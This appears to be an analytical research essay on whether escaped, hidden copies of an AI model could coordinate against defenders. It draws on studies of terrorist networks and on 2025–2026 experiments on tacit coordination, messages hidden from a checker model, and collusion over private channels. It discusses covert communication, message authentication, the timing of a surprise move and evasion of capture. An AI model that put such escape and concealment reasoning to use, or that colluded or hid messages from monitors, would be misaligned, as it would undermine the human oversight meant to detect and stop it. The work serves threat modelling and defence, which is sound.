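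Suppose a silent copy chooses wrongly 20% of the time because it lacks a fact that another copy has. If the right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, a message containing the fact is worth 0.2 × 10, or 2. The copies should accept a loss of security of up to 2 to send it, even though their goals are identical. If they chose wrongly only 5% of the time, the limit would be 0.5.

This is a single choice without punishment, so the limit of 2 is not directly comparable with the 1.44 of the human example. A copy that shares the leader's goal and lacks only a fact will also act on a message without any threat, whereas in the human example an order about the last attack was useless.

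Nobody knows whether 20% is realistic. Copies would probably make more such mistakes after months on different machines than just after separating, and more when facing different defenders than when working in similar surroundings.

Even copies with the same information can fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination when the agents have the same goal. Their example is choosing which side of the road to drive on, where either side works if everyone picks the same one. Identical reasoning would probably help copies make the same choice, but it would hurt them when they needed to do different things.

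Suppose ten copies must move to ten equally good machines, each of which can run only one. If they all reason the same way from the same facts, they may all choose the same machine. If each chooses at random, they will all end up on different machines fewer than four times in 10,000. They could avoid collisions by giving each copy a number before they separate, but only if they foresee the need.

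### What still exposes them

Hammond and colleagues explain that if agents have the same preferences and can communicate, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow. The announcer has no reason to lie, and the others have no reason to do anything else. But they expect coordination to remain difficult where messages are too slow or have too many drawbacks. The risk of detection could be one of those drawbacks.

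In a footnote to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) suggests that AIs could open e-mail accounts and write to each other. That would be easy for AIs allowed to use the internet, but when hidden copies do it, each account leaves a record with its provider, and the owner of a hijacked computer may notice the connection. Encryption can hide the contents of messages, but investigators may still be able to see which machines are in contact and search them.

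Copies would avoid some of the risks that human operatives run. They don't need to travel to meetings, and they have no relatives for the police to watch. But a person in hiding can think without anyone noticing, while a copy uses electricity and processor time whenever it is active. A copy that exists only as a stored file is harder to notice, but it cannot read messages or respond to events.

Management by exception, in which operatives attack the usual target unless ordered otherwise, might suit copies well. People can come to disagree about which target is the usual one, but copies could carry identical instructions and would probably interpret them alike, so they might need few exceptions. However, the instructions would date from before the copies separated. If defenders later changed their methods, more exceptions would arise just when sending messages had become more dangerous.

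### How a copy can tell who is writing

A copy that receives a message has to decide whether another copy sent it. The message's style and reasoning are weak evidence, because anyone with the weights can run the model and produce something similar. That includes the company that trained the model and, if the model is open, anyone who downloads it.

The copies could use digital signatures instead. Each copy would sign its messages with a secret key, and the others could check the signature without being able to forge it. But defenders who seized a copy's machine might also obtain its key, and could then impersonate that copy to the others.

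Arbel and colleagues propose something similar for legal use of AI, in which AIs would run companies that humans owned and would need a company's digital certificate to act on its behalf. A registry and the courts would support the arrangement. Hidden copies could use certificates too, but if defenders stole a certificate, the copies would have no registry to consult. They would have to warn each other by message, and every recipient would have to decide whether the warning was genuine.

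Defenders could isolate the copies from one another by forging a minority of their messages, without blocking any. In the example above, a copy that ignores its messages chooses correctly 80% of the time. If every forged message leads it to the wrong choice and every genuine one to the right choice, it should stop following them once more than 20% are forged.

Shared goals do not solve this problem, because they remove the reason to lie only if everyone who can send a message is on the same side.

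### What replaces threats

A human leader who threatens an operative risks creating an informer. A leader of AI copies might instead restore a copy to an earlier state, alter its weights or delete it, and a deleted copy cannot become an informer.

Shulman takes this furthest. He argues that emulations that cared more about shared aims than about themselves would agree to be deleted after a short time and replaced with fresh copies of the same saved state, before their experiences could change their values. A government could staff an army or police force with billions of copies kept loyal in this way. Emulations could also help inspect other countries for treaty violations, and regular resets would keep them from passing on the secrets they saw.

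Resetting a hidden copy would erase what it has learned. A copy that had learned how defenders detected transfers would lose that knowledge unless it first saved it or told the other copies. Keeping the copy's memory would preserve the knowledge but might let its aims drift. Human leaders do not have this choice because they cannot return an operative to the state he was in when he joined.

Deletion also requires access to the machine. If a copy controls the computer it runs on, a leader elsewhere can delete it only by persuading it to cooperate or by installing a remote control in advance. Defenders would look for that remote control too, and if they found a command that made every copy delete itself, they could use it to end the whole operation.

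Changing a copy's weights could correct a mistaken aim, but it would make the copies less alike. Hammond and colleagues trained one version of a model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, then had them decide how to make way for an emergency vehicle. The two versions failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the original model, even though both had the goal of letting the vehicle through.

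If a leader loses too little by deleting copies, discipline could weaken among those that care about their own survival. In Shapiro's model, a leader prefers keeping an obedient operative to starting again with a new one only if punishing causes the leader a large enough loss. With the values for copies, that loss has to be at least 0.04. If it were smaller, the leader would replace obedient and disobedient copies alike. A copy that expected deletion whatever it did would have no selfish reason to obey, and it might hide from the leader as well as from the defenders.

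*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of what AI systems provably cannot do, includes a proof that a self-interested agent cannot have perfect control over a functionally identical copy of itself. Copies that share an aim about the world would have less need for such control, because each would already want to follow the plan.

### Superorganism or quarrelling parts

Shulman calls a group of emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for its aims a superorganism, by analogy with colonies of social insects. He expects competition to favour such groups. They could copy a worker at its most productive, use the copy for a short task and delete it without objection. They could also take risks that selfish individuals would refuse. A superorganism that won a war but lost 90% of its members could replace them as soon as it had built new hardware.

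In a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument from emulations to intelligent software in general.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination." He observed that families and firms share values more closely than nations do, and he doubted that software would remove the difficulty of sharing values on a large scale. Copies that worked on different tasks would adapt to them, and it might be impossible to merge what they had learned into one mind. Constantly replacing the copies would keep their values the same but slow innovation, and checking them for differences in values could take substantial resources.

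Shulman's remedy of short lives and frequent resets addresses the worry about values better than the worry about knowledge. Hanson conceded in a note added later that copies with the same training would agree on values more easily and could coordinate "a bit better". He also argued that contracts and property rights could provide most of the benefits Shulman expected from shared values. That argument is weaker for hidden copies, which could not take each other to court, so shared values would matter more for them.

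The need to hide may also favour less obedient copies. Suppose copies that obey orders to communicate have a 5% chance of discovery each month, and copies that ignore those orders have a 1% chance. After a year, about 54% of the obedient copies and 89% of the silent ones would remain. If the group began with equal numbers of each and made no new copies, silent copies would then make up about 62% of it. This could happen only if the copies already differed in their willingness to obey, perhaps because of their experiences or because someone had altered them.

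*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) also gives reasons to doubt that a shared goal is enough. It argues that agents with similar goals can obstruct each other until none succeeds, and that AIs given delegated work may develop aims of their own, such as survival or influence. Its comparison with genes that work against other genes in the same body is a useful warning, but those genes are not identical copies with identical interests.

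Karnofsky worries about many copies mainly because of their number. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. A population that large, with human skills, could threaten civilization if it acted together. Karnofsky says he is assuming the AIs coordinate, so his essay shows what coordinated copies might achieve but offers little evidence that they would coordinate.

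Most of the copies in his scenario also work openly for companies and behave well while they wait for an opportunity, so they don't have to hide the way a covert cell does. Some set up a headquarters, perhaps on property that human allies rent, where they can make plans and run servers safely. This headquarters would be a safe haven in Shapiro's sense. If the copies could not get one, the experience of hunted human groups would be more relevant.

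Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if a few companies each ran their best AIs in a million copies, "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. He was describing whose values would guide the world's AIs, and for that purpose it may be reasonable to count a million copies as one mind. It is less reasonable for hidden copies, which may be unable to act together on their shared values if they cannot exchange information safely.

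### Relying on a twin's reasoning

Copies with selfish aims might still cooperate if each could count on the others to reason as it did. They could do this without exchanging messages, so it would not reduce their security. Philosophers have discussed the idea for decades through a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) describes two people in separate rooms who are each offered $1,000. Each also receives $1 million, but only if the other turns down the $1,000. If both refuse, they get $1 million each, and if both accept, they get only $1,000 each. Yet each person is $1,000 better off accepting, whatever the other does.

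Lewis argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma is the same puzzle as Newcomb's Problem, in which someone is offered $1,000 and receives a million dollars if a predictor has foreseen that she will refuse it. The other prisoner's choice serves as the prediction, because what someone like you does in the same situation is evidence of what you will do.

The evidence need not be very good. Let r be the smaller prize divided by the larger one. Refusing has the higher expected value, calculated from what each choice indicates about the other person, if the chance that the two will choose alike is above

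(1 + r)/2

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. A player who treats their own choice as evidence of the prediction does better to leave the $1,000 if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Copies of an AI could probably predict each other's choices much more accurately than that. But if betraying the others brought half as much as their cooperation was worth, the required accuracy would be 75%, and copies with different information might not reach it.

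People who reason in this way follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the choice that would be the best news about what will happen. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of the choice matter. *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a version of the dilemma in which two people know that they think alike, and explains that evidential theory recommends cooperation and causal theory recommends betrayal.

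Lewis sides with causal decision theory. He would take the $1,000 however alike the prisoners were, because refusing it cannot make the other prisoner refuse. Two copies that reasoned as Lewis does would therefore betray each other, and each would miss out on nearly a million dollars. Copies that reason identically will probably make the same choice, but whether they cooperate depends on how they reason.

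Leslie (1991) thinks Lewis doesn't accept how strong his own points are. Leslie imagines a universe in which his exact double lives in the other half. If Leslie throws a stone, the double throws one too, so Leslie can ensure that a bird dies there by throwing a stone here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it just as good as real causation for ensuring that something gets done.

Leslie's example depends on an exact double in exactly the same circumstances. *Impossibility Results in AI* objects that cooperation based on similar reasoning needs strong assumptions, including simple games and exactly the same conditions. Hidden copies would have different information, and current models usually choose their words partly at random, so even the same prompt can produce different decisions. Under Lewis's formula, the copies need only be similar enough for the stakes involved, which answers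 part of this objection.

But the formula does not help when a copy lacks a fact. A copy that learns of an inspection from an e-mail can ask itself what another copy would do after reading the same e-mail, but it cannot predict what the other copy will do without knowing what that copy has read. Reasoning about another copy can therefore reduce conflicts over selfish aims, but the copies still have to warn each other.

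### What defenders learn from one captured copy

When police catch a human operative, they may learn names, addresses and plans. If they seize a running AI copy and manage to extract its weights, they can make many duplicates of it and watch how each reacts to a different trap, which they cannot do with a person.

Shulman describes how the owners of emulations could put copies through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect their software, to find out where their loyalties lay. Defenders could use the same tests on a captured copy to learn how the rest would respond to a forged message, a blocked account or an apparently safe machine. Lewis gives simulation as the best example of a process that might predict a person's choice, which means making a replica of the person, putting it in a replica of his situation and seeing what it does. Even an imperfect replica has some predictive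 value.

The similarity that lets copies anticipate one another would therefore also help their opponents. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of being captured in a given month. If one capture lets defenders find all the others, a group of ten copies has just under a 10% chance of losing everything that month, and a group of a hundred has a 63% chance. Making more copies would let the group do more, but would also raise the chance of losing them all at once.

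In the worst case for the copies, defenders could capture one and use it to predict how the others would behave. That would not reveal where the others are, unless their behaviour leaves a trace that defenders can search for. The captured copy might also recognize that it was being tested and behave differently. The other copies would by then have had different experiences, so the captured one would not predict them perfectly.

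The defenders could often begin this work without capturing anything. If the escaped model came from a company, the company would still have the weights, and anyone can test an open model. But the defenders would lack the instructions, notes and keys that a particular copy had with it, which they could get from a captured machine.

The copies could make themselves harder to predict by basing some of their choices on a secret list of random numbers. Copies with the same list could still coordinate, but defenders might get the list from a captured copy. To limit the damage, the copies would have to divide into cells with different lists, which would make it harder for copies in different cells to predict each other.

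## Which plans need central control

Copies that split into cells, so that one capture reveals less, would also find it harder to follow a single plan. How much this hurts them depends on the plan. If a thousand copies are each earning money for a common aim and fifty stop contributing, the group still gets about 95% of the money. But if the thousand are waiting to act by surprise on the same day, one copy that acts a week early can alert defenders and ruin the plan. A group that needs outsiders to think it harmless can likewise lose that reputation if one member hurts someone.

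The militants who killed President Anwar al-Sadat of Egypt in October 1981 planned both an assassination, which took only a small team, and an insurrection to follow it, which needed many groups to rise together. *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones 2008) describes them as a loose coalition of groups that disagreed about whether to strike. To prevent leaks and arguments, the plotters told many local leaders very late, some only hours beforehand. The assassination succeeded, but the authorities crushed the insurrection within days and put more than 300 members on trial.

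### One early mover

Suppose 1,000 copies have agreed to wait, and each has a 0.1% chance of ever acting early. If their errors are independent, the chance that none acts early is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If one early act would ruin the plan, the plan will probably fail, even though each copy is 99.9% reliable. For a 90% chance that none acts early, each copy's chance of doing so would have to be no more than about 1 in 9,500, or about 1 in 9.5 million if there were a million copies.

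At the other extreme, whatever makes one copy act early makes all 1,000 do so. The chance that none acts early is then 99.9%, but any failure involves every copy. This is correlated deviation, in which many copies depart from a plan together for the same reason.

Between the extremes, copies might err in groups. For example, the copies in one group might share notes that the other groups never see.

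| How the copies err | Chance that none acts early | Copies that act early if any do |
|---|---|---|
| each separately | 37% | usually one or two |
| in 100 groups of 10 | 90% | usually 10 |
| in 10 groups of 100 | 99% | usually 100 |
| all together | 99.9% | 1,000 |

The number of separate decisions the population makes is what matters, and it depends on where the errors come from. A flaw in the weights, an ambiguous phrase in instructions that every copy carries, or a false news report that they all read would move the population towards the bottom of the table. Randomness in how a model picks its words would move it towards the top, as would local events, such as a technician preparing to wipe one machine.

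Waiting makes it more likely that at least one copy errs, because the copies' experiences diverge and give them more reasons to err separately. The risk also accumulates. If the 0.1% is a daily chance and the wait lasts 30 days, a fully correlated population still has a 97% chance of finishing the wait without an error, while an independent one has practically none.

Separate errors can also become a shared one if the copies can see what the others do. An early attack that reaches the news might convince the rest that the plan has begun, or that it has failed and waiting is pointless. If they all followed the first one to move, there would be a 63% chance that all 1,000 acted early.

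Some plans can survive a few mistakes. If the copies err independently and the plan fails only when more than three of them act early, its chance of success rises from 37% to 98%. This tolerance doesn't help when the copies' errors are fully correlated, because if one acts early, they all do.

Independence is an advantage when a single success is enough. If 1,000 copies each have an independent 0.1% chance of breaking into a well-guarded system, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If they all try the same thing, so they all succeed or all fail, the chance is only 0.1%. Similarity helps copies wait together, but it would make them worse at finding a weakness by trying many approaches.

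### Leaderless resistance

Some human movements have chosen plans that need no central control, such as leaderless resistance. Louis Beam, a Klansman and later a neo-Nazi, is generally considered the first important proponent of this strategy, according to ADL's *Louis Beam*. He published an essay on it in 1983 and a second version in 1992. He credited the idea to Ulius Amoss, allegedly an American intelligence officer, who feared in the early 1960s that communists were about to take over the country.

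Beam argued that governments easily infiltrate pyramid-shaped organizations, so he wanted independent cells that reported to nobody. In a passage reproduced in the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Louis Beam* (2010), he predicted that their members would "react to objective events in the same way". He expected this correlated behaviour to replace orders. That assumption is doubtful for people, since even members of Jemaah Islamiyah who had the same information disagreed about whether to fight in Ambon. It is more plausible for copies of one AI that have the same instructions and read the same news.

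Beam's idea spread through the far right after he spoke at a meeting in Estes Park, Colorado, in October 1992, according to an op-ed from the Washington research institute FDD (2010). The op-ed quotes him as saying that the last thing the government would want was "a thousand different small phantom cells opposing them."

Garfinkel's *Leaderless resistance today* includes a chronology of far-right violence from the years around Beam's first essay. In 1983, members of several groups formed a cell called the Order, which robbed banks and armoured cars around Seattle and murdered Alan Berg, a Jewish radio host in Denver. Associates of another group attacked a pawnshop owner they mistakenly thought was Jewish. These crimes needed no coordination across the movement, but they did not bring about the separate white nation that Beam wanted. The chronology cannot show that his essay inspired them,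 since some began within months of its publication.

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF), a radical environmentalist group, is a better test because it openly adopted this structure. It had no official members, and anyone could act in its name by following three guidelines: inflict economic damage on those who profit from destroying nature, educate the public, and take all necessary precautions against harming people or animals. *The Earth Liberation Front and Environmental Terrorism* (Leader and Probst, 2003) reports that the ELF and its sister organization, the Animal Liberation Front, were believed responsible for about 600 criminal acts and $43 million in damage between 1996 and 2002.

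The damage averaged about $72,000 per act, though by Garfinkel's figures the fires set at the Vail ski resort in October 1998 caused $12 million of the total. Each attack did its damage whether or not other cells acted, so the campaign did not need a timetable.

The ELF had only its guidelines to restrain people who acted in its name. In November 1997, arsonists destroyed a government horse corral in Oregon but left 488 wild horses and 51 burros unharmed. Earlier that year, someone had spiked trees at a logging site in the ELF's name, and tree spikes can injure the people who cut the wood. The ELF had no leader who could have expelled that person.

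*Notes to the Underground*, which draws on interviews with former ELF affiliates, found that cells with no direct links still passed on information by claiming responsibility for attacks in places that other cells were known to read. Garfinkel adds that news coverage makes successful attacks more likely to be copied, while failures are soon forgotten. Hidden copies of an AI could also learn from the news, without a link between machines that defenders could trace. But defenders could read the same news, and an early act by one copy could prompt the others to act.

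Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), which Garfinkel compares with the ELF, depended on much more coordination. Founded in England in 1999, SHAC tried to close a large animal-testing company by driving away the firms it relied on. In 2000, protesters leaked a list of the company's biggest shareholders, and several sold their shares. In 2002, the company's insurer withdrew after attacks on its own offices and harassment of its staff.

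SHAC described itself as a campaign rather than a group and denied organizing illegal acts. Garfinkel thinks this was largely for show, since someone had to obtain the confidential documents, run the websites and send thousands of subscribers the time and place of each protest. Concentrating pressure on one supplier after another is harder without someone choosing the next one.

Garfinkel calls the adoption of leaderless resistance "an admission of failure" and argues that it cannot bring about political change, because politics requires organization and decisions. This seems too strong for a movement that only wants to make something expensive, as the ELF did with its fires. The argument is more convincing when the aim requires a bargain, because nobody in a leaderless movement can promise that the attacks will stop. Garfinkel also expects such movements to remain violent.

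### Al-Qa'ida and the weaknesses of networks

Networks fall between hierarchies and complete independence. Their members cooperate over long periods but have no central authority to settle disputes. Many scholars thought this structure made terrorist and criminal networks faster and more adaptable than the governments pursuing them. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones argue that networks survive more easily but that their members have much more difficulty acting together.

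One of their examples is the Quebec Liberation Front, a loose collection of cells made up of friends and relatives. In October 1970, one cell kidnapped a British diplomat. Another cell, apparently unaware of the first cell's strategy, kidnapped Quebec's labour minister, Pierre Laporte. The first cell offered to release both hostages if the government met two of the group's demands, while the second threatened to kill Laporte unless it met all of them. By the end of the year, Laporte was dead and the group had lost its popular support. The two cells were on friendly terms and both wanted an independent Quebec, but they failed because they could not communicate reliably.

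Giving up central control did not always make groups safer. In Italy in the 1970s, some left-wing organizations let local leaders recruit whole groups of supporters without background checks, and the state infiltrated them heavily. The Red Brigades became more centralized partly to control recruitment. Copies of an AI would avoid this problem because they would not need to recruit strangers.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones chose well-known networks because these should have best supported the view they were criticizing, and they acknowledge that the cases are not representative. Hierarchies also quarrel and misjudge their opponents. The cases are therefore good evidence that networks have these weaknesses, but weaker evidence that a hierarchy would have avoided them.

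The argument was mainly about al-Qa'ida. By 2008, Marc Sageman, who had studied how people joined the movement through friends and family, was arguing that it no longer existed as an organization or an operational force. Bruce Hoffman, another terrorism scholar, replied that its central leadership still functioned. He and others cited American and British intelligence assessments that al-Qa'ida was still planning and commanding operations from the Afghanistan-Pakistan border. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones thought that it was still operating but was much more dispersed than before.

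Bin Laden's letters suggest that both men were partly right, since al-Qa'ida still had a centre but regional groups often ignored it.

The two sides disagreed less about which attacks needed central control. Before 2001, al-Qa'ida's top council considered all major operations, and its leaders closely supervised both the 1998 embassy bombings and the September 11 attacks. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones, nearly all jihadist attacks between 2001 and 2008 were on non-governmental targets, and local groups appear to have initiated all of them. Hoffman would probably have disputed that local groups initiated them all, since British officials had linked many plots to al-Qa'ida in Pakistan.

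Local groups often made mistakes. In Madrid in 2004, three of the bombers' thirteen bombs failed to explode, and evidence from one of them led police to arrests within days. But the other ten killed 191 people. The attack did not require any other cell to act at the right moment, so poor coordination across the wider movement did not prevent it.

Al-Qa'ida has since survived for a long time in this form. CTC Sentinel (2025) describes it as highly decentralized, with branches from the Sahel to South Asia and deeper roots in Africa than at almost any point in its history. But most observers consider it less of a threat outside its home regions than the Islamic State is. This fits the claim that networks are better at surviving than at acting together, although it could also be explained by governments hunting al-Qa'ida much harder than they did before 2001.

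### What pressure on communication does

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones advise governments to reduce communication within illicit networks and make it harder for them to reach decisions. They cite a drug-trafficking network in Montreal. Over two years, the police repeatedly seized its shipments but left the network in place so they could gather intelligence. The traffickers learned little from the seizures. They blamed one another and took greater risks to make up their losses, and the network eventually collapsed.

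Shapiro often recommends almost the opposite, which is to make leaders need more control so that they communicate more and expose themselves. For example, a government could publicize embezzlement within a group, which would push its leaders to demand more records that troops might later capture. Officials could also publicize some arrests more than others. Operatives would then be less sure which attacks had political value, so leaders would have to direct them more closely. If the uncertainty became great enough, the group might give up terrorism.

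Shapiro also raises the main objection to pressure that reduces control. If a government cracks down on leaders who were restraining their operatives, he expects violence to rise in the short term. The group may lose support as a result, but he doubts that a government should accept more indiscriminate killing in return. The size of the increase is uncertain from the studies of leaders' deaths. Pressure can also make a conflict harder to end, because leaders who want to stop may no longer be able to restrain their operatives, and the government then has to kill or imprison everyone. In Northern Ireland, Britain needed someone to negotiate with. But easing the pressure also gives a group less reason to negotiate, and Shapiro offers no general rule for how much pressure is right.

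Whether a loss of control helps or hurts the public depends partly on what the leaders were using it for. They may have been holding operatives back for one large attack, stopping them from killing bystanders, or both. In the first case, the result may be several small, early attacks that reveal the group. If the leaders were protecting bystanders, more bystanders will die.

Either could happen with hidden copies of an AI. Suppose pressure on their communications causes 1,000 waiting copies to make errors independently, as in the first row of the table. There is then a 63% chance that at least one acts early, though usually no more than one or two would. Defenders might learn of the population while the harm was still small. But a copy out of contact might miss an instruction to leave a hospital's computers alone. And if the copies had behaved harmlessly only because the plan required it,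 they would have less reason to keep doing so once they believed the plan had failed.

Copies that err together would give less warning than copies that err independently. Suppose defenders think there is a 10% chance that 1,000 hidden copies exist, and that they would notice if any copy acted early. They then see nothing during a period in which each copy would have had a 0.1% chance of acting. If the copies would err independently, the defenders should lower their estimate to about 4%. If the copies would all err together, the estimate should stay at almost exactly 10%. Defenders who were reassured by the quiet would therefore be assuming, perhaps without realizing it, that the copies were independent.

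A crackdown could even prompt the copies to act at the same time without orders. If a government publicly announced a campaign to shut them down, every copy that followed the news would learn of it and might decide that it had to act immediately. Beam hoped that events would prompt his cells to act in this way, and copies of one model would be more likely than his followers to reach the same conclusion as one another.

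Shapiro's worry about how a conflict ends would be more serious for copies. If the copies had lost contact with their leader, defenders would have to find each one. Finding 99% of 1,000 copies would leave ten, and if those could still replicate, they would need fewer than seven doublings to reach 1,000 again. A leader still in contact with all the copies could order them to stop, but defenders would benefit only if they could persuade the leader to give that order or give it themselves. Otherwise, the same contact would help the leader hold the copies back until the plan was ready.

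## Experiments on whether copies coordinate and stay aligned with each other

Researchers can test part of this without letting a model escape, by running several copies of it and checking whether they follow the same plan. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have measured how well copies agree when they cannot talk, how much talking helps when they have different information, whether they keep the same preferences, and whether they trust or protect each other.

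### Agreement without a channel

Sending messages makes hidden copies less secure, so they would do best if they could agree without sending any. People sometimes manage this by choosing whatever stands out. Two strangers who win a prize only if they name the same number from 1 to 100 often say 1, 50 or 100.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on problems of this kind, including 28 multiple-choice questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier study. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in different orders. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options, so random guessing scores about 1. If 90 answers to a question with four options split 60, 10, 10 and 10, two answers match 48% of the time and the score is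 1.9.

When asked simply to pick an answer, the models agreed with each other more often than people did. Their lead narrowed when the instruction was to coordinate, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. Models from one family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups because their answers varied less. Copies may therefore need less communication than people, partly because they tend to give the same answer whether or not they are trying to agree.

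But such agreement can depend on trivial details. Asking one model, GPT-oss-120B, to reason for longer did not help. After reasoning, it often settled on the first option listed, although the order was random. Two copies that saw the same options in a different order would then choose differently, so even a small difference in information could stop them from agreeing.

Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, tested whether one copy of a model could leave a message in ordinary text for another copy to find. In their game, the first copy receives two words, learns which is the target and writes a description of each. The second copy sees only the words and descriptions and has to name the target. Shirnin and Kudelya then repeated the game with the other word as the target and counted a success only if the second copy was right both times, which would happen 25% of the time by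 guessing.

In one condition, the sender could write anything, including the answer itself. In the other, it had to avoid any signal that an uninformed reader would notice, and a separate model checked the text. The table gives success rates over 300 word pairs.

| Model | Free to write anything | Told to conceal | Told to conceal, with flagged texts counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96% | 92% |
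| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 65% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96% | 54% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80% | 39% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 97% | 39% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 24% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69% | 9% | 5% |

Having to hide made coordination much harder for six of the seven models, as the tradeoff would suggest. Some of these failures were mundane, since DeepSeek V4 Pro often used up its text allowance while working out what to write. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated almost as well when it had to hide, which makes it the more important case for judging future systems.

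Even for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the checker flagged about 5% of the successful pairs, or roughly 2.4% per text, since each pair needed two texts. If the flags were independent, a group would have an even chance of being flagged at least once after sending 28 such texts. With gpt-oss-120b, it would reach an even chance after four or five.

The checker was also a weak opponent because it was a small model that did not know about the game, whereas the second copy knew there was a signal to find. Defenders who had the same model as the second copy could give it the same instructions and might read the text just as well.

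Shirnin and Kudelya also paired three of the models with each other, using 30 word pairs on which all three had already succeeded with their own copies. Success ranged from 40% to 83%, averaging 62%. They compare this with 100% for copies of one model, but that figure follows from how they chose the word pairs. Over the full 300 word pairs, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.6 Plus had succeeded with their own copies less than 40% of the time. Copies probably understand each other better than different models do, but this comparison cannot show by how much.

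On the same 30 pairs, the sender tried to trick the second copy into naming the wrong word. When it also had to conceal what it was doing, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time. This small test of trust suggests that copies could be easy to deceive if defenders used the same model to write to them.

### A private channel

Copies that can talk privately might also conspire against one another. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) set up teams of AI agents that had to divide work for a shared score. The agents assigned software jobs, arranged transfers of hospital patients or scheduled meetings. In most experiments, all agents on a team ran on the same model.

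In the main experiment, two members had a private channel as well as the public one. The comparison teams had only the public channel. Nakamura and colleagues measured how much reward each agent lost by not making its best choice, given what the others had done. The pair had an advantage if its members lost less on average than the rest of the team.

| Change compared with teams that had no private channel | Not told to collude | Told to maximize the pair's own reward |
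|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose messages looked clearly more collusive | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues describe the first column as evidence of "unprompted collusion". The count of 11 is weak evidence on its own. If a private channel made no difference, the pair's advantage would rise by chance in about half of the models. It would rise in 11 or more about 32% of the time, but in 15 or more only about 1% of the time. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra way to communicate.

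The results are stronger for agents that were told to collude, and they are relevant to the agents' preferences. Different instructions were enough to turn some copies against others with the same weights.

Colluding copies did not always work together well. When pairs claimed authority over other agents or offered to trade favours, their worst-case losses were more than two and a half times as large as without persuasion. In those cases, both members had chosen the same task because it was the best one for each. Some agents also planned in their messages to collude but then made ordinary choices, so a leader who read only the messages would have overestimated his control.

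Another experiment tested trust more directly by having several copies of GPT-4.1-mini repeat a false claim about one agent, for instance that it was away on a trip all week. The other agents' belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of copies repeating it, although the team's overall score changed less. Copies that judge a report by how many others repeat it would be vulnerable to an opponent who can forge many messages. Checking claims against shared records reduced this problem, but hidden copies might have no safe place to keep such records.

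### How teams of copies fail

Copies interfere with each other's work even when they have no reason to compete. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of AI agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add one feature to the same software, and the two features were compatible but affected overlapping code. The agents worked on separate machines, saw only their own instructions and could message each other at any time. The combined program had to pass the tests for both features.

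Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent that did both jobs. The paired agents had no conflict of interest, so the most likely causes are differences in information and poor communication.

When Khatua and colleagues removed the agents' message channel, the success rate did not change significantly, although the agents more often made edits that clashed. Agents that could send messages spent up to 20% of their steps doing so. They could agree on who would change which lines and still write incompatible code, because they had not discussed what the code should do. Hidden copies that communicated like this would increase their risk of detection and gain little control.

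The timing of messages mattered more. Edits clashed 29% of the time when an agent sent a plan in its first message, and 52% of the time when it did not. This suggests that copies might coordinate better if they can plan before they separate.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failures to find their causes. In 42%, one agent had explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it had not. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to exchange the necessary information. Shapiro's models assume that an operative who receives a message understands it and can act on it, so they leave out most of these failures.

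Trust may explain some of them. Khatua and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that training makes models demand evidence for what they are told, which is sensible when a user might be lying. An agent on a separate machine cannot check its partner's work, so it has to either take the partner's word or ignore it.

In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some of the decline may come from having more features to fit together. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better. But *AECP* (October 2026) still treats the gap between what agents say and what they do as a problem to solve. It proposes recording each agent's commitments and checking the finished code against them. This suits agents working openly, but a hidden group would be creating the kind of file that troops captured from al-Qa'ida in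 Iraq.

Agreement can be a problem too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which AI agents answered a question, saw each other's answers and revised their own. It compared 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one.

Mistakes were common in both groups, and 91% of the successful debates contained at least one. The failed teams differed mainly in that they did not recover from their mistakes.

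| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| The team kept to a wrong way of seeing the question | 8% | 60% |
| The team agreed too early | 20% | 71% |

When teams failed, those made up of one model had fewer communication problems than mixed teams but more trouble recovering from a mistake. Pitre and colleagues suggest that agents running on the same model coordinate easily but share blind spots. This is the closest thing in these experiments to correlated deviation. However, the comparison covers only how teams failed, so it does not show that same-model teams failed more often.

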